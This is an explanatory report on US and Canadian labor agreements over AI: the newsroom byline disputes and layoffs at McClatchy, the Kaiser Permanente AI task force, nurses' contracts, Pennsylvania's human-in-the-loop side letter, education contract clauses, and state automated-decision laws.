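| Centre Daily Times, Pennsylvania (no union then) | "Reporting by" the original reporter; "produced with AI assistance" |
| Miami Herald | "Produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter |
| Sacramento Bee | "Edited by" a named editor; "produced with AI assistance" |

More than 30 of the Sacramento Bee's 40 journalists were withholding their bylines, according to CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee’s use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026). Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter and vice chair of the union, covers traffic deaths and interviews the families of people killed. She told Columbia Journalism Review that she now had to explain to them that her employer might feed their story to a chatbot and get back five takeaways.

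Withholding a byline hurts the company and can also hurt reporters. Nelson said McClatchy needed reporters' names to show "authority" to Google, whose changes to its search algorithms have cut publishers' traffic. Reporters at the Idaho Statesman worried that anyone who refused to sign AI versions would fall behind in page views, which managers track. By management's account, not everyone objected. Vetter said reporters in Wichita and Raleigh had chosen to put their names on CSA stories because they had substantially reworked the drafts.

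The NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI* reports that all seven journalists at the Centre Daily Times asked McClatchy to recognize their union after the company began putting their bylines on AI-written stories. In August, they ratified an agreement that lets them withhold their names from AI-assisted stories without penalty, which addresses the concern in Idaho. The protest spread to another chain in October, when journalists at two Ohio newspapers withheld their bylines over an AI tool from USA TODAY Co., according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026).

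Readers have less protection than reporters. After an April update, the CSA no longer automatically added an AI disclaimer to the explainers written for Google, so journalists had to insert it themselves. McClatchy also took down the AI guidelines it had posted on the Herald's website. A few months earlier, Bryan Clark, an opinion writer and union officer at the Idaho Statesman, had called the Herald's AI policy "not necessarily terrible" but said the company could change it whenever it liked.

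### Bargaining over the word "substantially"

The Washington and Idaho unions had been negotiating with McClatchy over AI since mid-2025. Their proposals didn't ban AI outright but included labels on AI content, human review, bans on deepfakes and on impersonating journalists, and a guarantee that AI wouldn't replace reporters, according to The Stranger's *The McClatchy News Group Is Pushing AI. Their Union Is Pushing Back*.

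Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) shows that much of the negotiation was about single words. The unions wanted to require human direction and editorial review for any content "created by Generative AI", in nearly the same terms as the Ziff Davis contract. McClatchy crossed out the sentence and suggested limiting the requirement to content "substantially created" by AI.

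The extra word could decide a dispute over the CSA, though it would matter little for a tool that writes from nothing. With the CSA, a reporter finds the facts and writes the article, and Claude then shortens it and rewrites the sentences. McClatchy could argue that the reporter had substantially created the result, so nobody had to review it. The company's stated policy requires review anyway, but the union wanted a requirement it could take to an arbitrator.

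The draft also barred generative AI from newsgathering, and McClatchy had agreed to that by January. The draft's examples of newsgathering were interviewing sources and submitting public records requests. Politico's clause has much broader examples, such as organizing and recording information, but it permits AI with oversight. The narrower definition is understandable for a ban. If it had included organizing information, Nicole Blanchard, an investigative reporter at the Idaho Statesman, might have been unable to use AI to compile a list of a podcast's guests, which she was pleased to have done.

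The unions also had trouble with their own wording. A ban on AI images could stop a newspaper from showing how a flood would spread across a floodplain, or from reconstructing a crime scene. Clark said the unions were really trying to ban images, video and audio that a reasonable viewer might take for real.

In July 2026, union members at McClatchy's newspapers in Washington and Idaho ratified a contract that bars the company from using AI to replace staff or impersonate journalists.

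### The September layoffs

On September 10, McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionized workers at 17 publications. They made up about 40% of the company's unionized employees, according to The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). The Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 22 union members, including Clark. The Centre Daily Times lost three of its five news reporters about a month after ratifying its agreement. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the company also laid off the reporter who covered city hall and local schools in Tacoma.

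The AI clauses didn't prevent any of this. In Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future*, Lange said the word "directly" in the Sacramento contract leaves the company a lot of room. McClatchy can point to a shrinking business. In *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that executives told staff in November paid digital subscribers had fallen 17% in a year and unique visitors 39%. The executives also said the traditional local news model was no longer viable and presented an AI-focused plan that includes four new AI-driven websites on subjects such as crime and camping.

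Clark thinks the Idaho contract is stronger, because it forbids replacing union work with AI whatever the reason for the layoffs. He said the union would go to arbitration very quickly if McClatchy tried to do this. The clause should work if the Statesman starts using AI to generate reports of council meetings that a laid-off reporter used to attend. It doesn't apply if the paper stops covering the council, since no AI has taken over the work. The new websites would be harder to judge, because if McClatchy moves money from local reporting to an AI-driven site about camping, the union would have to show that the site does work its members used to do, and most of them were covering schools and city halls.

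## Hospital workers: the Kaiser Permanente agreement on AI

The newsroom disputes mostly began after a publisher had chosen or launched an AI tool. In 2025, unions at Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit health insurer that runs its own hospitals and clinics, tried to get involved earlier, while the company was still deciding which problems AI should solve. They won a joint task force and a promise that employees' input would shape new technology, but they did not win the power to refuse a tool.

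Kaiser has 12.9 million members and more than 240,000 employees. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of those employees, including nurses, technicians and service workers. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes the talks from direct observation, which is rare in research on bargaining.

The researchers were judging an approach that one of them had recommended. Before the talks, Thomas Kochan of MIT had advised both sides on AI and suggested that they create a separate group to negotiate it. Kaiser then allowed the team to observe on condition that they stop advising the negotiators and let both sides comment on a draft. The researchers sat in on some of the unions' private meetings but none of management's, so they know more about the unions' reasons than about management's.

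### How the two sides set up the talks

After several years of strikes and competitive pressure, Kaiser and its unions formed a formal partnership in 1997 that is still in place. One of its first results was an agreement on employment and income security that protects workers against layoffs when Kaiser restructures or adopts new technology. Screenwriters and journalists had no comparable protection when they began bargaining over AI. The researchers think the security agreement helps explain why job security came up only briefly in the Kaiser talks.

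In February 2025, about 300 Alliance leaders and 80 Kaiser leaders held a joint conference to prepare for negotiations. Unions and employers normally prepare separately so that each can argue frankly in private. Some participants in two workshops on AI feared for their jobs, others already used AI at work, and still others wanted to know how to influence the tools they expected to get.

Negotiations opened on May 5. A subgroup of 17 union and 17 management representatives discussed AI, with two facilitators and more than 20 observers. By August 22, it had met six times, for two or three days each, and had spent over 150 hours on the subject.

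The subgroup used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains what it needs and why, and they look for a solution together instead of trading fixed demands. The facilitators gave the example of two people who want the same orange, one for the juice and the other for the peel. Both can have everything they need, but they will discover this only if they explain their reasons. The subgroup also heard from Kaiser's vice president for AI and from a surgeon who had helped introduce a surgical robot. Some members used ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to sort the two sides' interests into categories.

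Both sides drafted the subgroup's charter, which assigned it to develop recommendations to "engage on and optimize the use of technology". That wording focused the discussion on how Kaiser should use AI and left little room to question whether to use it.

### What each side wanted

Both sides wanted better care for patients. They worried that patients would not trust Kaiser to handle their data, particularly in Black communities with historical reasons for suspicion. Both also wanted to preserve the "human touch" in healthcare. Kochan and colleagues observe that people list this as an interest only once they can imagine care without a human.

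Managers mostly wanted speed, arguing that Kaiser had to evaluate, buy and introduce AI tools quickly to stay competitive and that delays could also harm patients. Union representatives answered that late consultation caused many of the delays, because workers found a tool's flaws only after Kaiser had paid for it. They described tools that arrived before anyone asked for workers' views, and cases in which Kaiser asked for advice but did not use it.

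The unions also wanted to know how Kaiser used AI in hiring, promotion and performance evaluation. They feared that software could monitor employees' work and lead to discipline without their understanding the system or even knowing about it. If AI changed a job so much that its title changed, they wanted a union to keep representing the people who did it.

Some managers told the researchers privately that they saw little value in some of Kaiser's existing joint committees and doubted that a new one on AI would be different. Some union representatives suspected this and complained among themselves, but the full subgroup never discussed the concern directly. Leaving it undiscussed was a serious problem for a method that depends on both sides explaining what they need, and the researchers say it slowed the talks. Few of the managers present had any say over which technology Kaiser bought, and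 some union members wondered who did.

### When involvement at "inception" begins

The longest argument was over when workers should first have a say. Union representatives wanted involvement "at inception", meaning when someone defines the problem. Several argued that existing partnership agreements already required this. Managers agreed that early involvement could help, but some thought it couldn't realistically begin before planning for implementation started.

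Suppose nurses on a hospital ward spend too long writing notes at the end of a shift. Under the unions' approach, nurses would help decide whether the problem was the notes or a shortage of staff, and only then whether software would solve it. Some managers favored having Kaiser choose note-writing software first and then ask the nurses how to introduce it. The nurses might greatly improve the software, but it would be too late to argue that the ward needed another nurse instead.

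Managers said purchasing decisions involved confidential information and specialized knowledge, and that Kaiser's regions and units made many of them separately. One manager warned that the word "inception" would produce grievances. Ideas and pilot projects start in many places, so the two sides could repeatedly disagree about whether Kaiser had brought in the union early enough.

That objection to the word is reasonable, but it is a weaker objection to the idea, because a clause could have required notice at an event with a date, such as a request for vendor bids or the approval of a pilot. Politico's notice clause has such a trigger. The Kaiser negotiators dropped the word without choosing a substitute. The final text promises employee input into the technology "lifecycle", which "may include" identifying the problem.

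### Whether workers without a license can override AI

The word "override" caused a similar dispute. Managers repeatedly pointed out that the law already makes licensed staff, such as doctors and nurses, responsible for their decisions. They implied that this gave people enough authority to reject an AI recommendation. But the Alliance also represents many workers who have no license, and its representatives wanted those workers' judgment protected too.

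For example, an AI scheduling system might recommend an appointment in ten days for a patient who sounds too ill to wait. A nurse taking the call could cite her professional duty and book an earlier visit. An appointment clerk who has heard thousands of such calls might be equally sure that the patient should be seen sooner, but would have no license to cite if a supervisor objected.

A license may also give less protection than managers suggested. The union National Nurses United surveyed 2,300 of its members in 2024. According to Healthcare Brew, 29% of respondents said they couldn't override AI with their own clinical judgment, and nearly half said automated reports often didn't match their assessments. The results suggest that some nurses feel unable to use the authority their license gives them, though a union's survey of its own members isn't a neutral measure of hospital practice.

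The negotiators settled the dispute by agreeing that AI would complement "clinical judgment and professional practice", adding the second phrase to cover workers outside clinical jobs. The text doesn't use the word "override", but it calls for "human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate". It doesn't specify who can intervene or who decides what is appropriate. The agreement now gives the clerk's experience some recognition, but it doesn't clearly protect her from discipline if she books the earlier appointment against the system's advice.

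### Whether Kaiser must list the AI it already uses

Union members repeatedly asked for an inventory of Kaiser's AI tools, including AI features inside older software. Managers repeatedly replied that this might not be feasible. The researchers attribute the difficulty partly to Kaiser's decentralized purchasing, though they note that few IT professionals were present to explain what an inventory would involve.

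Kaiser has published principles requiring its AI to be reliable, equitable and transparent, but it can't easily check that its tools follow them if it doesn't know which AI tools it uses. A complete inventory might well be impractical in an organization this large, particularly as vendors add AI to ordinary software. A list of tools that evaluate workers or recommend treatment would be shorter and would cover the uses that worried the unions most.

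The final agreement requires neither. It says only that the task force will discuss "current technology utilization". The unions can still use their general legal right to information they need for bargaining, but they will have trouble asking about a tool if they don't know it exists.

### The agreed text

The final wording, in Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), contains three broad commitments, a notice rule, and plans for two joint structures.

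| Subject | What the parties agreed | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Relational care | AI will complement workers' judgment, and people will be able to intervene | "As appropriate" |
| Employee voice | The task force and frontline teams will bring employees' input into the technology lifecycle | The stages "may include" problem identification and design |
| Ethical use | It is "essential to avoid discrimination, bias, or inequity" | No test or standard for deciding whether a tool is biased |
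| Monitoring | Kaiser will inform the union of new AI for monitoring productivity or performance | "Per local practice"; existing tools are outside the rule |
| Task force | Five union and five management members will discuss AI plans and make recommendations | Covers projects in at least two of Kaiser's regional markets, and others only if both sides agree |
| Frontline teams | Kaiser and the unions will train teams to propose uses of technology and share their ideas | No commitment to fund or adopt an idea |

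The monitoring rule is the clearest duty in the text, though it requires Kaiser to inform the union, not to get its consent. It is also the only duty with its own restriction on disputes. The union can pursue a breach "exclusively" through the local contract, not through the dispute procedures in the national agreement. If Kaiser introduced the same monitoring software in four regions without telling the unions, they would have to bring separate cases under their local contracts. They could get different rulings, because the duty depends on local practice.

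In a drafting note beside the section on ethical use, the negotiators wrote that they would move the words "hiring, performance evaluation and corrective action" to the task force's list of topics. The move gave the unions' concerns about personnel decisions less binding force. Had the words stayed in the ethics section, a union could have cited them in arguing that a biased hiring tool broke the agreement. On the task force's list, they are subjects that its discussions "may include".

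The negotiators settled on the task force after several other proposals failed. The unions had suggested joining Kaiser's existing technology committees, but managers objected that those committees handled financial and confidential matters. Some participants wanted to assign AI issues to a successful joint task force on affordability, but others thought its agenda was already too full. The researchers also worried that a group set up to cut costs might favor AI that replaces workers, though they did not hear anyone raise this concern.

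The frontline teams existed before the agreement. Kaiser has more than 3,500 of them, in which workers and managers from the same department, often with doctors or dentists, meet to improve how they work. The agreement asks the teams to look for problems that technology could help with, and calls for improving the database that records their projects. By September 2026, Kaiser was upgrading the database to make AI pilots visible across the organization, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*. The upgrade would give workers part of the inventory they had asked for, but it would mainly cover projects that the teams themselves propose. Tools that executives buy for a whole region might never appear in it.

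The agreement doesn't settle who will sort the teams' ideas. Even one idea per team per year would mean about 14 every working day, far too many for a ten-member task force. The subgroup considered giving the job to regional labor-management councils but concluded they were too busy and too different from one another. Kochan and colleagues regard the lack of a group between the teams and the task force as a key problem, because studies of similar programs suggest that workers stop contributing ideas when nobody responds.

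### A right to advise, not to refuse

Screenwriters and actors can refuse some uses of AI, but the AI agreement doesn't give Kaiser's workers that right. The unions have five of the ten seats on the task force, so they can't outvote management. Even a majority would achieve little, because the task force only makes recommendations. Kaiser doesn't have to follow them, explain why it rejected them, or delay a project while the task force considers it.

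If Kaiser planned to have AI draft replies to patients' messages in two regions, the union members could ask for a trial on one ward first, but Kaiser could decline and go ahead. The local unions could then rely on their existing rights, since the agreement says task force discussion "does not supplant" local notice and bargaining. That bargaining would mostly concern the tool's effects on workers.

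The unions did get Kaiser to agree to discuss the problems it tries to solve with AI and the products it considers. These may be only permissive subjects of bargaining, which an employer can legally refuse to negotiate. Early discussion can also help the unions more than a later veto would, if the discussion changes what Kaiser buys.

Kaiser will probably listen to workers more when it needs their cooperation. Nurses who distrust a tool that drafts notes can ignore it or rewrite everything it produces, which wastes Kaiser's money. In the talks, managers seemed to accept that frontline workers would look to their union representatives for reassurance about AI. This gives the unions some influence over tools that depend on workers using them. They have less influence over software that runs without workers' help, such as a program that scores employees from existing records or answers calls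 that a clerk used to take. Workers are also most likely to want to stop these tools. Without a duty to act on what workers say, the task force has the same weakness as the public input exercises that some AI companies have run.

Kochan and colleagues conclude that traditional bargaining could not have produced this agreement. That is plausible for the task force and the frontline teams, which took a lot of joint design, but one case isn't enough to prove it. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the method got workers more than hard bargaining would have. Writers and actors bargained in the traditional way, with long strikes, and won terms that an arbitrator can enforce. The researchers themselves say that the three commitments set no "clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails", and suggest that local contracts may deal more with such protections.

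### The breakdown over pay

The committee in charge of the national talks approved the AI text on August 22, 2025. Pay was much harder to settle. The Alliance wanted raises that would make up for inflation since its last contract, while Kaiser expected difficult years ahead. The old contract expired on September 30. Kaiser offered 21.5% over four years in early October, and the Alliance unions then held a five-day strike that month.

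In early 2026, Kaiser ended national bargaining and took the remaining issues to each local union. Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) dates this decision to January, and the MIT researchers date the announcement to February. A union of nurses and other clinicians in Southern California and Hawaii struck for four weeks by the researchers' count and five by Kaiser's. Kaiser also sued the Alliance and all its member unions in federal court.

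The unions eventually settled for the 21.5% that Kaiser had offered in October. On April 16, 2026, Kaiser announced that members had ratified 52 local contracts covering more than 61,000 employees. The two sides had not used the cooperative method from the AI talks in the rest of the negotiations, but they kept the AI text. The researchers commend them for keeping to it after what they describe as the most bitter breakdown in the partnership's history.

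### Where the AI text ended up

It is less clear which document now contains the AI agreement and how long the agreement will last. The researchers report that in March 2026 the parties agreed to add it to each local contract. But in the same month, Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), an offer to unions in Oregon and Hawaii, set out a different arrangement for some of the national terms.

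Under that proposal, terms on mandatory subjects of bargaining, such as pay and benefits, would move to the local contracts. Terms on permissive subjects would go into a new "Partnership Addendum", along with any tentative agreements already reached on them. The proposal doesn't mention AI, but its examples of permissive subjects include the frontline teams, the partnership's structure and two other task forces. By that logic, the AI task force would belong in the addendum. The rule on AI monitoring would fit better in the local contracts, because monitoring is a working condition. Kaiser and the unions were to finish sorting the subjects after ratification, so they could have split the AI text between the local contracts and the addendum.

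How secure the agreement is depends on which document contains it. The proposed local contracts in Oregon and Hawaii would run until June 1, 2029. The addendum would initially run until December 31, 2026, while the parties discussed how to "reconstitute" their partnership and decided how long the addendum should last. If they couldn't agree, it would last as long as the underlying partnership agreement. The published copy of the proposal is unsigned, and the final terms may differ. The researchers' account is better evidence of what the parties agreed, but if the task force did go into the addendum, its future depends on talks that were due to end this month.

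The pay dispute also delayed the AI work. The agreement gave regional councils until April 1, 2026, to decide who would support the frontline teams, and that date passed before Kaiser announced the ratification votes. The parties had 120 days from ratification to set up the task force, so the deadline would be mid-August if the period began with Kaiser's announcement. In July, the researchers still listed the task force's launch as a next step. MIT Sloan's September summary says that a senior task force "set enterprise-wide AI strategy", but it summarizes the July report, so it is weak evidence that the task force has met.

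### The nurses' contract at Allegheny General Hospital

Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh won AI protections in autumn 2026 by a faster and more conventional route. Their negotiations began in September. On October 15, they voted 99% in favor of authorizing a strike, and on October 26 they ratified a contract that runs until October 13, 2029 (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*). The contract covers about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners represented by SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania.

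The contract contains the hospital's first agreement on AI, which Goldstein says is intended "to protect staffing ratios and nurses’ clinical judgment". This stated purpose leaves open whether the hospital must give notice of new tools and what happens if it breaks the agreement, but it is more specific than most of what Kaiser and the Alliance agreed to.

A clause that protects a staffing ratio is relatively easy to enforce because the ratio is a number. Suppose a ward must have one nurse for every four patients, and the hospital installs AI that watches patients for signs of deterioration. Managers might argue that each nurse can now look after six. If the contract keeps the ratio the same whatever software the hospital uses, an arbitrator can decide the case by counting the nurses and patients on the shift. Nobody has to prove that AI caused a job loss, which the journalists' layoff clauses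 generally require. The hospital can still buy the software, but it can't use it to justify giving each nurse more patients.

Clinical judgment is harder to protect, for the same reasons the Kaiser negotiators struggled with "override". The Pittsburgh nurses had one advantage. Everyone in their bargaining unit has a license, so they didn't have to find wording that would also cover clerks and technicians.

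Other nurses have won AI terms under the threat or pressure of a strike. In February 2026, a union of more than 4,000 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian reached a tentative deal that included its first AI safeguards, during what Fortune (2026) called New York City's largest nursing strike in decades. Staffing and pay were major issues in both disputes, so the nurses might not have threatened or held a strike over AI alone. For the Pittsburgh nurses, though, AI and staffing were partly the same issue. Their union had complained that the hospital was getting more patients and sicker ones, and the new contract raises staffing levels across the hospital's units. Without a limit on AI, the hospital could have used new software as a reason to lower those levels again.

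## Public employees and university staff

Hospital nurses in Pittsburgh and New York won their AI terms by striking or threatening to. Most public employees can't lawfully strike, and state law often limits what their unions can negotiate. Their contracts also matter to people who have no part in the talks, such as applicants for food assistance whose applications AI might misread and students it might grade incorrectly.

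### What changes when the employer is a government

One federal statute determines whether a private company must bargain over AI, but state legislatures make the rules for state and local employers, and some addressed technology long before generative AI. Pennsylvania's Public Employe Relations Act of 1970 lists "utilization of technology" among the managerial matters over which a public employer need not bargain. If the union asks, the employer must "meet and discuss" policies that affect working conditions, but the employer makes the final decision. Washington's 2002 statute for state employees barred agencies from bargaining over "the use of technology" at all. A bill introduced there in 2025 would have made an exception for some uses of AI.

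California requires local governments to notify unions in writing before adopting certain rules. A clause in a San Francisco transit agency contract, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Clause in Contracts*, applies this duty to any proposed "ordinance, regulation or policy" on generative AI within the scope of bargaining. A purchase alone doesn't trigger the duty, so if the agency bought an AI scheduling program without adopting a policy on it, the union would probably have to rely on its general bargaining rights.

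A legislature can also take away the right to bargain. Utah banned collective bargaining by public employees in February 2025, then repealed the ban in December after opponents gathered enough signatures to force a referendum.

Many federal employees lost their bargaining rights by presidential order. The 1978 statute that grants those rights lets the president exclude agencies whose main work is intelligence, investigation or national security. In March 2025, President Trump used that power to exclude much of the federal government, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, and a second order in August added NASA and others. Unions sued, but Veterans Affairs ended most of its union contracts that August. If one of those contracts had required a nurse to review AI recommendations, the department could have dropped the requirement without negotiating, while a private hospital would have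 had to follow it until the contract expired.

### Pennsylvania's agreement with SEIU Local 668

SEIU Local 668 represents nearly 10,000 Pennsylvania state employees, mainly in social services and benefits. In January 2024, the state began testing ChatGPT with 175 employees, and union president Steve Catanese asked for an agreement to protect members' jobs. The state had no legal duty to negotiate over its choice of technology, but it agreed to talk. Catanese was pleasantly surprised when discussions that winter led to a deal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (2026).

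In March 2025, the talks produced a public letter from Governor Josh Shapiro with eight commitments and a side letter, which is a supplement to the union contract. Partnership on AI's *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections* describes the side letter as binding. A later governor could withdraw the public letter, but the side letter is an agreement with the union.

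The best-known promise about jobs is in the governor's letter. As quoted in Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has ‘real promise’* (2025), the state will adopt generative AI to improve efficiency, "not with the agenda of substituting Commonwealth employees with AI". This describes the state's motive and doesn't guarantee anyone a job. Employees in the test reported saving an average of 95 minutes a day, about a fifth of a 7.5-hour day. Across all 175 of them, that equals about 37 full-time jobs, though people's estimates of their own time savings can be far off. If the state found it needed fewer staff and left posts empty as people retired, it could still say that it never had an agenda of replacing them.

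The side letter requires a "human in the loop" when the state uses generative AI, meaning that employees "oversee, review, and guide" what the tools produce. Miller and Conti-Cook, who both advised Catanese during the talks, write in *Bargaining Victory* (2025) that this oversight applies at every step, not just at the end. They report that the letter also includes safeguards against discrimination, monitoring for biased effects, and a definition of a public worker as a person. The screenwriters' similar definition has practical effect because fees and credits depend on who counts as a writer. Pennsylvania's will matter most if other contract terms, such as the rules for filling a vacancy, depend on who counts as an employee.

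Human review could help the public as much as the staff, since an employee who catches an error in a benefits case may keep a family from losing food assistance. But two of the state's most visible AI tools may fall outside the rule because they don't generate anything. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government* describes a tool that checks documents people upload to the Department of Human Services. In its first months, it scanned nearly 400,000 documents and flagged about 30% for problems such as blurriness. The state also rebuilt its unemployment chatbots to match questions to approved answers and pass anything else to a person. After the relaunch, the number of people whose questions the benefits chatbot handled without staff rose by about 65%.

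These seem fairly safe uses of AI, and a blurry document is easier to replace on the day it is uploaded than weeks later. But the chatbot may reduce the work available to staff more than a tool that drafts emails would. A rule that covers only generative AI could therefore miss some of the software that matters most to claimants and the employees who serve them.

Even where the rule applies, reviewers have to be able to spot the mistakes. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, asked in The Inquirer whether they get enough training to identify "subtle or nonobvious errors". They also need enough time, as reviewers in newsrooms do, and the published descriptions of the agreement mention no limit on how much one person reviews.

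The agreement also created a joint group of union members and Human Services managers. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, caseworkers in the group discussed how AI could help with their duties, and the state used their ideas to improve COMPASS, its online system for benefits applications. The changes were meant to speed up applications and reduce errors in food assistance. Kaiser's task force had not publicly achieved as much by this fall, though the only account of the Pennsylvania group's work comes from the employer.

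The side letter has no end date, so it can outlast both the current contract and Shapiro's administration. No arbitration over it appears to have become public. Catanese told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the protection isn't "fully guaranteed forever" but is more than almost any other public employee in the country has. The nonprofit Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers*, which covers this agreement and two European ones, concludes that union leaders may need outside help to design long-term protection against job losses.

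### Four education contracts

Some of the clearest AI clauses in the public sector are in school and university contracts. The teachers' union AFT (2026) has collected several, and *Bargaining AI in Higher Ed*, from NEA, the largest US teachers' union, quotes others.

| Contract | When the clause applies | What the employer must do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| City University of New York (2023–27) | Every course, online or in person | Have someone in an instructional job title teach it | Use AI for much of the teaching and grading |
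| Eastern Illinois University (2026) | A layoff or reduced appointment would be a "direct result" of generative AI | Keep the position at its current level | Leave vacancies unfilled; cut jobs to save money |
| University of Michigan library, archive and museum staff (2025–29) | AI would assist an employee's work, or copy the employee's voice or likeness | Leave the use of AI to the employee's judgment; get written consent for a copy | Possibly use AI to do the work without the employee |
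| St. Paul public schools (2025) | A job cut would be an "immediate and foreseeable result" of generative AI, or a personnel decision would rest solely on AI data | Keep the job; have some other basis for the decision | Cut jobs later; use AI data as one factor |

The City University of New York (CUNY) clause requires the instructor of record for every course, the "individual appointed to teach" it, to hold an instructional staff title. It doesn't mention AI. Like the screenwriters' rule on authorship, it applies no matter how good the software is, and enforcing it doesn't require proof of why a teacher lost a job. If the university listed a course with a chatbot as its only instructor, the union could prove the breach from the course schedule.

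The clause also benefits students, because every course must have a person who is responsible for it. But it doesn't specify how much that person must teach. An instructor could satisfy the clause by supervising an AI tutor for 400 students and reviewing only the grades that students appealed. Rules on class size and workload would have to prevent that. The union also sought protection for professional staff who work outside the classroom but failed to get it, so the university has more freedom to replace an academic adviser than a lecturer.

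New York bars public employees from striking. In return, state law generally keeps an expired contract's terms in force until the two sides agree on a new one, so CUNY couldn't drop the clause simply by letting the contract expire in 2027.

At Eastern Illinois, as for journalists, the main difficulty is proving that AI caused a layoff. The Daily Eastern News (2025) reported that in October 2025, before the memorandum existed, the university eliminated 17 staff positions, didn't renew the annual contracts of 27 instructors and academic support professionals, and left 19 vacancies unfilled. The university's president blamed lost revenue, including more than $1 million in federal funding. The memorandum wouldn't have prevented those cuts. It probably doesn't apply to the buyouts the university introduced in July 2026 under its *Voluntary Separation Incentive Program (VSIP)* (2026) either, because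 people who leave voluntarily aren't laid off.

The memorandum's other sentence could be more useful. The university "assures" the union that generative AI will support employees' expertise, "not replace it". If an academic adviser took a buyout and a chatbot began advising her students, the union could argue that the university had replaced her expertise even though it had laid nobody off. The university would answer that the sentence protects only current employees and that she had left.

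Small differences in wording can decide such cases. Rowan College at Burlington County in New Jersey promises that AI "shall not cause" a reduction in any faculty member's base workload, but it rules out cutting the number of employees only when the cut is "based solely upon" the use of AI. A college with a budget deficit and a new AI grading system would have two reasons for a layoff, so the second promise wouldn't apply. The first might still apply if AI took over a course that a remaining professor used to teach.

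The St. Paul clause on discipline has a similar weakness. A principal can't give a teacher a poor evaluation solely because an AI tool scored her lessons badly, but the principal could visit the classroom for ten minutes and cite both the score and the visit. The clause still ensures that a person looks at the case before the school acts, and it covers involuntary transfers as well as discipline.

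The Michigan clause gives employees the most control over their own work. An archivist can decide whether AI is suitable for describing a collection of letters, a choice that most newsroom contracts leave to the publisher. Leaving this decision to the archivist could also help researchers who rely on the descriptions. But the clause covers AI that assists employees, so the university could argue that the clause doesn't apply when it sends a collection to an outside company for automated cataloging.

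The clauses set no penalties, as is usual, but an arbitrator can order a substantial remedy. AFT (2026) reported that on May 31, 2026, an arbitrator ordered Western Illinois University to offer five librarians and two other professionals their jobs back with back pay. The university had broken its contract with the same union that negotiated the Eastern Illinois memorandum. The case didn't involve AI, but a similar order after an AI layoff would help an employee far more than the damages available to film actors. For breaches in which nobody loses a job, such as leaving a course without a human instructor, an order to comply would be the more natural remedy.

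### Committees and access to information

Many universities have agreed only to discuss AI. Oregon State has a joint committee that must meet once a year and meets more often only if both sides want to, so a tool introduced just after one meeting could be in use for nearly a year before the next. The committee's members should have relevant knowledge of generative AI, which is not required of Kaiser's task force.

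Heartland Community College in Illinois gives its committee more information. The committee makes formal recommendations on proposed AI tools and policies for teaching and grading. When it asks about a tool, the college must disclose the vendor contract, the tool's purpose, the data it collects, and how it might affect faculty and students. The recommendations don't bind the college, but committee members can use the disclosures to point out problems, such as a vendor keeping students' essays. Kaiser's managers doubted they could list the AI tools they used, but a college has fewer tools to track, and Heartland has to provide information only on those the committee asks about.

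### State laws on automated decisions

Legislatures have begun to write some of these protections into law, which also helps workers without a union. A 2025 Illinois law requires a qualified individual to teach each community college course and forbids using AI in place of a faculty member as "the sole source of instruction". CUNY's union won much of the same protection in its contract. The Illinois law doesn't cover universities such as Eastern Illinois.

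New York enacted a broader law in 2024. Under the bill text quoted by AFT, the use of an automated decision-making system cannot alter existing state employees' conditions of employment, civil service status or bargaining unit membership. The protection covers only existing employees, so the state could still decline to replace a person who retires.

The quoted protection covers employees of the state, its agencies and its public authorities, but many of the people who decide benefits cases in New York City work for the city. Their union, DC 37, has criticized an AI tool used by the city's child welfare agency. In testimony reported in DC 37's *Making AI Work for Labor* (2026), the union said an audit had found that the tool relied on decade-old data and on proxies for race and income. It also argued that human oversight can prevent wrongful denials of food assistance and Medicaid. The union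 has an interest in keeping caseworkers' jobs, but the risk to applicants is still real, and an applicant wrongly denied Medicaid can't file a grievance under the union's contract.

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on automated decisions at work. Legislators returned to the subject with SB 947. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill covers software that produces scores, classifications or recommendations to "assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking". That would include a program that ranks employees without generating any text, which Pennsylvania's human review rule might not cover. The No Robot Bosses Act, a federal proposal described by the Center for American Progress, would bar employers from relying exclusively on automated systems to hire or fire people. It would also let workers dispute a system's output with a human, a right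 the quoted St. Paul clause does not include.

### The Ontario arbitration

When public employees can't strike, the law sometimes lets arbitrators write the contract terms the two sides can't agree on. This is called interest arbitration, and in Ontario it applies to hospitals and nursing homes. In the Politico case, by contrast, the arbitrator interpreted an existing clause.

In an award dated August 17, 2026, a three-member board chaired by Colin Johnston set terms for 14,000 technical and other health staff at 57 Ontario hospitals. Their union, OPSEU, had asked for a clause requiring hospitals to notify it whenever they anticipated using AI. The board refused because it considered the agreement's existing article on technological change broad enough to cover AI-related changes, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table*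 (2026).

OPSEU had asked only for notice, which wouldn't have let it delay or block anything. But the requirement was very broad. Hospitals use AI in scanners, scheduling programs and office software, and 57 of them might have had to send notices about routine updates that changed nobody's job. A proposal limited to tools that monitor staff or alter their duties would have been harder to dismiss as unnecessary.

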